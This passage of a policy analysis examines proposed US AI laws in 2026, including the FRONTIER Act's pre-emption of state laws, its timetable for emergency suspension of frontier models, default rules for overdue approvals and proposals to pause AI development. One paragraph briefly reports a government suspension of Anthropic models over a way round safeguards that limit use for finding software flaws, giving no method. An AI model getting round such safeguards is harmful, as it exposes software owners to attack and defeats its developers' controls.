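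Congress may also renew the ban. In 1998 it barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then extended the moratorium several times and made it permanent in 2016. By then, internet companies were used to the moratorium, and most states had never had such a tax to lose. A temporary ban on state AI safety laws could also become permanent if it came early, since few states have such laws yet. Even if the ban lapsed, states would be slow to start legislating again because many legislatures meet for only a few months a year.

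Companies also have reason to dislike a time limit, because they could not tell whether to plan for one set of rules or many. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argues for a consistent national approach. He says conflicting state rules cost small businesses most and might drive some services out of certain states. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

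That estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general, while the FRONTIER Act's ban covers far fewer of them. The state safety laws apply to the few companies that train the largest models, and they resemble each other, so the argument about small businesses and fifty conflicting rulebooks is weak here. A better argument for a national standard is that a federal office could combine incident reports from every state and compare them with intelligence the states don't see. The bill's sponsors also want to give developers "clear rules of the road", as Obernolte put it in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

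Opponents argue that states have acted while Congress has not. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current minimum into a "federal ceiling". More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that they predicted the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court against other state measures. That worry is about the wording of the ban, and an expiry date does little to address it, since a lawsuit can hold up a state law for much of the three years. Narrowing the ban to three subjects addresses it better. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* accepts that the July bill is an improvement but objects to pre-emption and to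 the removal of the draft's whistleblower protections.

California designed SB 53 to produce evidence about AI risks, and the first yearly reports under it are only now due. A ban in early 2027 would stop much of that evidence just as it began to appear, which is another reason for caution about timing.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor pre-emption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. An expiry date matters much less under this approach, because states could apply stronger rules without waiting for the federal law to expire. However, companies would no longer get a single standard.

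Courts would also have to decide which law is more protective. The federal bill's 72-hour deadline for developers to report an incident looks stricter than SB 53's usual 15 days, but it does not apply until the federal reporting system opens. Until then, the Californian rule is the only one in operation. Trahan has not released the full text, so it is unclear whether the revision deals with this. A floor, like an outright ban, needs a start date tied to working federal duties.

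### The bill after the 2026 elections

The bill will not become law in its present form. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed six sponsors, three from each party, and no action since the bill was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. Pending bills die when the current Congress ends in early January, so Trahan will have to introduce it again.

She will do so in a friendlier House. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats there and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. The new version would also require audits and disclosure of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI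 safety caucus that plans to write its own bills.

Passing the House would be easier than passing the Senate, where at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats to end debate. President Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. His administration has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws. In February it called Fiefia's proposal in Utah, which resembles SB 53, "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate. The president seems unlikely to sign a law that protects stricter versions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

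If the two sides negotiate, a time limit is an obvious compromise, since Trahan accepted one in June and it would give the president a national standard during his term. Democrats would do better to insist first that the ban start only when the federal duties do. If the ban lasted three years and the federal rules took three years to write, companies would be free of both state and federal rules for much of that time, and the ban would expire just as the federal rules arrived.

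Delay in Congress helps the states for now. From January, Democrats will hold 30 governorships and control the whole government in six more states. Fiefia plans to bring back his bill in Utah. Each new state law gives the industry another reason to want a national standard, but it also creates a group of officials and voters who would object to losing that law.

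## How could time limits work for approving or suspending AI models?

When the government misses a deadline on a suspended AI model, the law can either let the model return to use or keep it suspended. Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspension would lapse after at most 45 days unless the commerce secretary issued a longer order. This would protect developers from an endless shutdown, but a missed deadline could put a dangerous model back in use. For new models awaiting approval, the better default depends on how common unsafe models are and how much harm one could do.

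### A suspension with no timetable

American developers do not need the government's approval to release a model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme that could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The order disclaims any plan for compulsory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

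Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials worried about a way round the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. The department relied on export controls, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig believes no American government had used in this way before. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. It called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written evidence. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

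The suspension lasted 18 days, but Anthropic could not have known at the start how long it would last. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) criticises the government for improvising with powers that were not designed for AI and for giving the company no due process. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would replace this improvisation with a timetable.

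### An emergency order, day by day

Section 8 of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the commerce secretary stop or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An order could apply to the whole model, to one group of customers, or only while the model lacks a particular safeguard.

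The secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem. The secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait, but would have to explain why in writing.

The table assumes that the developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day and that the secretary uses all the time allowed.

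| Day | Step | If the government does nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once | The suspension continues |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing | The suspension continues |
| 40 | Last day for the secretary to hold the hearing and decide | The suspension continues for five more days |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it | The developer may resume |
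| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary has renewed it | The developer may resume |
| 225 | The first renewal lapses unless the secretary has renewed it again | The developer may resume |

At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order and let the developer see the information behind it. But the secretary, or an officer the secretary picked, would also decide the outcome. A final order would need a written finding and the facts supporting it, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals. Keeping a model suspended for a full year would take a final order and three renewals.

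A finding must include a technical assessment if the secretary has published methods for judging such risks. Section 8 does not require the secretary to publish any, so a secretary who published none could make a finding without that assessment.

Developers have reason to request a hearing early, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision, if that date falls before day 45. If the developer applies on day 1, the decision is due by day 31 and the secretary then has only until day 38 to issue a final order. If the developer doesn't apply, the secretary can issue a final order from day 11.

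### When the decision comes late

The secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order against the same activity is in force and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after deciding the hearing. Suppose a provisional order lapses on day 45. The developer asks for a hearing on day 10, but the hearing officer falls ill and the decision comes on day 46. The secretary can no longer issue a final order, even if the hearing confirmed the danger. A decision on day 43 would have missed the bill's 30-day limit for hearings but left two days to issue a final order.

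The secretary could not simply start again either. A second provisional order against the same activity must rest on facts that are "materially different" from those behind the first. A new incident would probably be enough, but it is less clear whether a new test showing the same danger would be. A secretary who forgot to renew a final order would face the same restriction, though new facts are more likely to have emerged by then.

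No other official could fill the gap, because Section 8 would be the only lawful way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who relied on a lesser security concern could perhaps still use export controls, so officials would have a reason to understate the danger.

Other parts of section 8 put the burden of delay on the developer. Except on constitutional grounds, courts could review a provisional order only after a final order had followed it. A suspension that lapsed on day 45 might therefore never come before a judge, and one as short as Fable 5's would end within those 45 days. A developer that believed the danger had passed could ask the secretary to lift the order. The secretary would have 14 days to answer, but the order would stay in force if no answer came.

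### The cost of releasing a model by default

A similar choice would arise if the government had to approve models before release. Bullock reports that senior officials have considered mandatory licensing based on the FDA's approach. Any such regulator would miss some deadlines, so the law would have to specify whether a model could be released when its review was overdue.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1 model in 50 is unsafe, that releasing an unsafe model does society 1,000 units of harm, and that releasing a safe one brings 10 units of benefit. Under deemed approval, each overdue application leads on average to 1/50 × 1,000 = 20 units of harm and 49/50 × 10 = 9.8 units of benefit, a net loss of 10.2. Keeping the model off the market gives zero, so waiting is better in this example.

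| Change to the starting numbers | Average loss | Average gain | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 9.8 | Wait |
| 1 model in 20 is unsafe | 50 | 9.5 | Wait |
| 1 model in 200 is unsafe | 5 | 9.95 | Release |
| An unsafe release costs 400 | 8 | 9.8 | Release |
| A safe release brings 25 | 20 | 24.5 | Release |

If *p* is the share of unsafe models, *L* the cost of an unsafe release and *B* the benefit of a safe one, deemed approval is better when *p* is less than B/(B + L). With a cost of 1,000 and a benefit of 10, deemed approval is better only if fewer than about 1 model in 101 is unsafe. If 1 model in 50 is unsafe, it is better only if an unsafe release costs less than 490 or a safe one brings a benefit of more than about 20.4, with the other value unchanged.

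So far the calculation treats an overdue model as lost for good, but the regulator will probably finish a few months late. Suppose the delay uses up a quarter of a safe model's benefit, an average loss of 2.45 units. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the completed review would stop more than about 12% of the unsafe models, since 12% of 20 units is about 2.4.

The harm from a mistake also depends on whether anyone can undo it. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published for anyone to download. A law could reasonably allow deemed approval for some models that run on the developer's servers and never for models with published weights. If the regulator clears the easy cases first, as drug reviewers seem to do, it should also expect overdue models to be riskier than average.

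Nobody knows the real numbers, and the chance of a catastrophe is especially hard to estimate because no release has yet caused one. If the worst-case loss were 100,000 units instead of 1,000, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 would make the two defaults equal.

### Should a late suspension lapse?

Unlike with an ordinary model, officials believe they have evidence against a model under an emergency order. If they are right one time in five, letting the model resume does 200 units of harm on average and brings 8 units of benefit. A government delay, such as one caused by a hearing officer's illness, doesn't make the model safer. On those numbers, the suspension should continue when the government is late, but the bill lets it end by default.

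The case for the bill's default rests on distrust of the secretary, who would both bring the case and decide the hearing. If a late decision kept the suspension in force, a secretary with weak evidence could avoid losing by never deciding, while the developer lost customers to its rivals. If most orders were pretexts and only 1 suspended model in 200 was dangerous, the calculation would favour letting the models resume. A suspension also does more damage than a delayed release, since businesses may already depend on the model.

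The disagreement is therefore mainly about how often the government would be right, and no one can know that before it has issued any orders. The bill seems right to make suspensions lapse by default, because a suspension that officials can prolong by doing nothing is too easy to abuse. But it goes too far when it ends the suspension of a model that a hearing has just found dangerous. Congress could let the federal court in Washington extend a provisional order once, by perhaps 14 days, if the government showed strong evidence of danger and explained the delay. The limit of one extension matters because judges might defer to the government on such a technical question and grant most requests. Even so, this would bring in a judge sooner than the bill does.

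### How long should an approval or a rule last?

One measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) estimate that this length doubles about every four months. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, estimates that the doubling time was about seven months over the longer period from 2019 to 2025.

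| Duration | Doublings at four months each | Doublings at seven months each |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, as for a final order | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1 year | 3 | 1.7 |
| 3 years | 9 | 5.1 |
| 5 years | 15 | 8.6 |

If a model can do 16 hours of a person's work, or two working days, then after five doublings a later model could do about 500 hours, or three months. After nine doublings, a model could do about 8,200 hours, or four years. A rule written for the first model might not suit either of the later ones.

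These trends are very uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time of task length since 2024 at 89 days, which would mean 12 doublings in three years. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent results by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the trend is hardest to measure for the most capable models, where it matters most. Progress could slow if money or computing power ran short. Danger also doesn't necessarily double when task length does, since a model might gain no dangerous skill for a year and then learn to help design a weapon.

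The best interval between reviews changes less than the pace of progress does. Suppose each review costs *c*, and each month without a review adds *g* to the monthly cost of an outdated rule. Reviewing every *T* months costs c/T + gT/2 a month on average, which is lowest when T = √(2c/g). If *c* is 18 and *g* is 0.25, again invented numbers, the best interval is 12 months. If rules go out of date 1.75 times as fast, which is the difference between doubling every seven months and every four, the best interval falls to about nine months. A legislature unsure which trend is right would lose little by choosing an interval between the two.

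Different parts of a law also become outdated at different speeds. A duty to publish a safety framework could stay sensible for a decade, while a rule that names a particular test may be useless within a year. It makes sense to put the duty in the statute with a review clause, and the test in a regulation that must be renewed every year. The formula also assumes that a rule gets worse gradually. If a new capability suddenly makes the rule useless, a yearly review will come too late.

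### Expiry by date or by event

An approval can also end after an event such as an incident, a new capability or a change to the model. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes a similar arrangement. If a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have specified protections in place or delay the model.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause work on models they could not make safe, and states that none has done anything meaningful to honour them. This is too sweeping, since Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. But Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge in February. Putting such a pledge into a statute would prevent a company from rewriting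 it before the triggering event occurs, because only the legislature can amend a statute.

Expiry by event, unlike expiry by date, depends on somebody noticing the event and reporting it. Often only the developer knows, and if every incident automatically ended an approval, developers would have a strong reason to hide incidents. An incident should therefore trigger a quick review, and the approval should end automatically only if the developer failed to report the incident.

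In the FRONTIER Act, events trigger reports rather than expiry. If new information, an emerging capability or a changed model undermines a verification organisation's earlier favourable assessment, the organisation has seven days to tell the developer and the under secretary. The developer then has seven days to describe its corrective action, and the organisation has another seven to judge whether that is enough. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. The under secretary could order a new assessment after a serious incident or a substantial modification. The model can stay in use throughout unless the secretary issues an emergency order.

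That leaves a gap for a model that has failed its assessment but does not pose an imminent danger. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports independent verification, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. A middle step would stop the developer from offering the model to new customers until it passed again. Some other proposals would act even later than the FRONTIER Act. Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring.

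If an approval ends when a model is modified, the law has to define how big the change must be. The bill's definition covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, if the change calls for a new risk assessment. Twenty small updates could together transform a model without any one of them meeting this test. A yearly expiry date would catch them, so the two kinds of expiry work best together. An approval could last a year, or end sooner if the developer made a substantial change. The bill's emergency orders deal better with modifications because, unless the order provides otherwise, they also cover fine-tuned or merged versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

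### Proposals for temporary and adaptable rules

Under the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, the whole federal scheme, including its transparency and audit duties and its freeze on state laws, would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Congress would have decided on renewal in about 2029, with three years of audits to learn from.

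Two of Bullock's arguments count against such a plan. He thinks the federal government needs to start building expertise now because it cannot do so in days or months once a crisis begins. Specialists would be harder to recruit to an office that might close in three years. He also expects the states to pass stronger laws as the risks become harder to deny, and the freeze would have stopped many of those laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He worries that Congress might never improve on its first attempt, which would leave the country with an inadequate framework from 2026. As a first step, he wants Congress to pass a similar bill that displaces fewer state laws and gives federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

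Other proposals treat rules as experiments. Sofia Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations for AI*, examines regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator waives or adapts rules for a few selected projects and watches the results. A regulator could learn a lot from them about frequent harms, such as a hiring tool that rejects good candidates, but much less about rare disasters. If 1 model in 50 is unsafe, a trial of ten models will include no unsafe one about 82% of the time, so the regulator will learn very little from a clean result. Careful firms may also be more likely to volunteer, which would make the results better than they would be across the industry.

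A law could also fix the goal and leave the methods open. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Companies would have to hire these regulators. The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations follow a similar plan. The bill's one standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each organisation proposes its own tests, and the under secretary must revoke its licence if new technology makes those tests obsolete. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" won't work.

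The main objection is that developers would choose and pay the people who judge them. Bullock expects auditors under Illinois's audit law to lower their standards as they compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks federal rules on conflicts of interest could prevent that if officials enforce them well. Fathom also has an interest in the outcome because it developed the approach it recommends. Still, licensed verifiers could replace an outdated test in weeks, while Congress might take years.

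### Pausing until an agency exists

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, which they define to include systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was "up and running" and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The office's summary includes no end date for the pause and no fallback, so if the agency never opened, the pause would presumably last until Congress repealed it.

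This default favours people who want development to stop. It would also make AI companies the new agency's strongest supporters, much as the threat of a burial ban gave waste companies a reason to want treatment standards. But anyone who preferred the pause to the rules could prolong it by denying the agency funding or blocking the appointment of its head. Similarly, Senate Republicans refused to confirm a director for the consumer finance agency that the Dodd-Frank Act created in July 2010. President Obama appointed one during a recess in January 2012, and the agency issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, two and a half years after the law passed, even though the president supported the agency.

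A president who disliked the pause could instead declare the agency ready with a small staff and minimal rules. The bill would therefore need to specify who decides whether the agency is ready, and by what test. It already provides for an advisory board of independent experts, which could be required to publicly confirm the decision.

An earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The moratorium would continue until a new law "expressly terminates" it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. It would therefore stay in place if a broad AI law didn't mention it, or if 41 senators blocked a vote on ending it.

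Pauses of a fixed length have the opposite weakness, because they end whether or not any rules are ready. In 2023 more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders asked AI laboratories to stop for at least six months, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. If a law imposed a six-month pause, companies could wait for it to end and would have a reason to slow the rule-makers down.

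An indefinite pause might not last either. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said they would support slowing down if other countries did too. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements but would not wait for them, so American companies would stop while foreign rivals continued. Pressure to end the pause would grow with every month the agency was late. Before any safety rules existed, Congress might repeal the pause, or a president might decline to enforce it, as happened with the TikTok ban.

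Congress could avoid both problems by setting a date, perhaps two years after enactment, and a fallback in case the agency isn't ready by then. For example, developers could resume work only on models no more capable than those already on the market, and only after an outside audit. Opponents of AI could not prolong a complete ban by blocking the agency. The fallback would have to be stricter than the rules companies expect from the agency, or companies would have a reason to keep the agency from opening.
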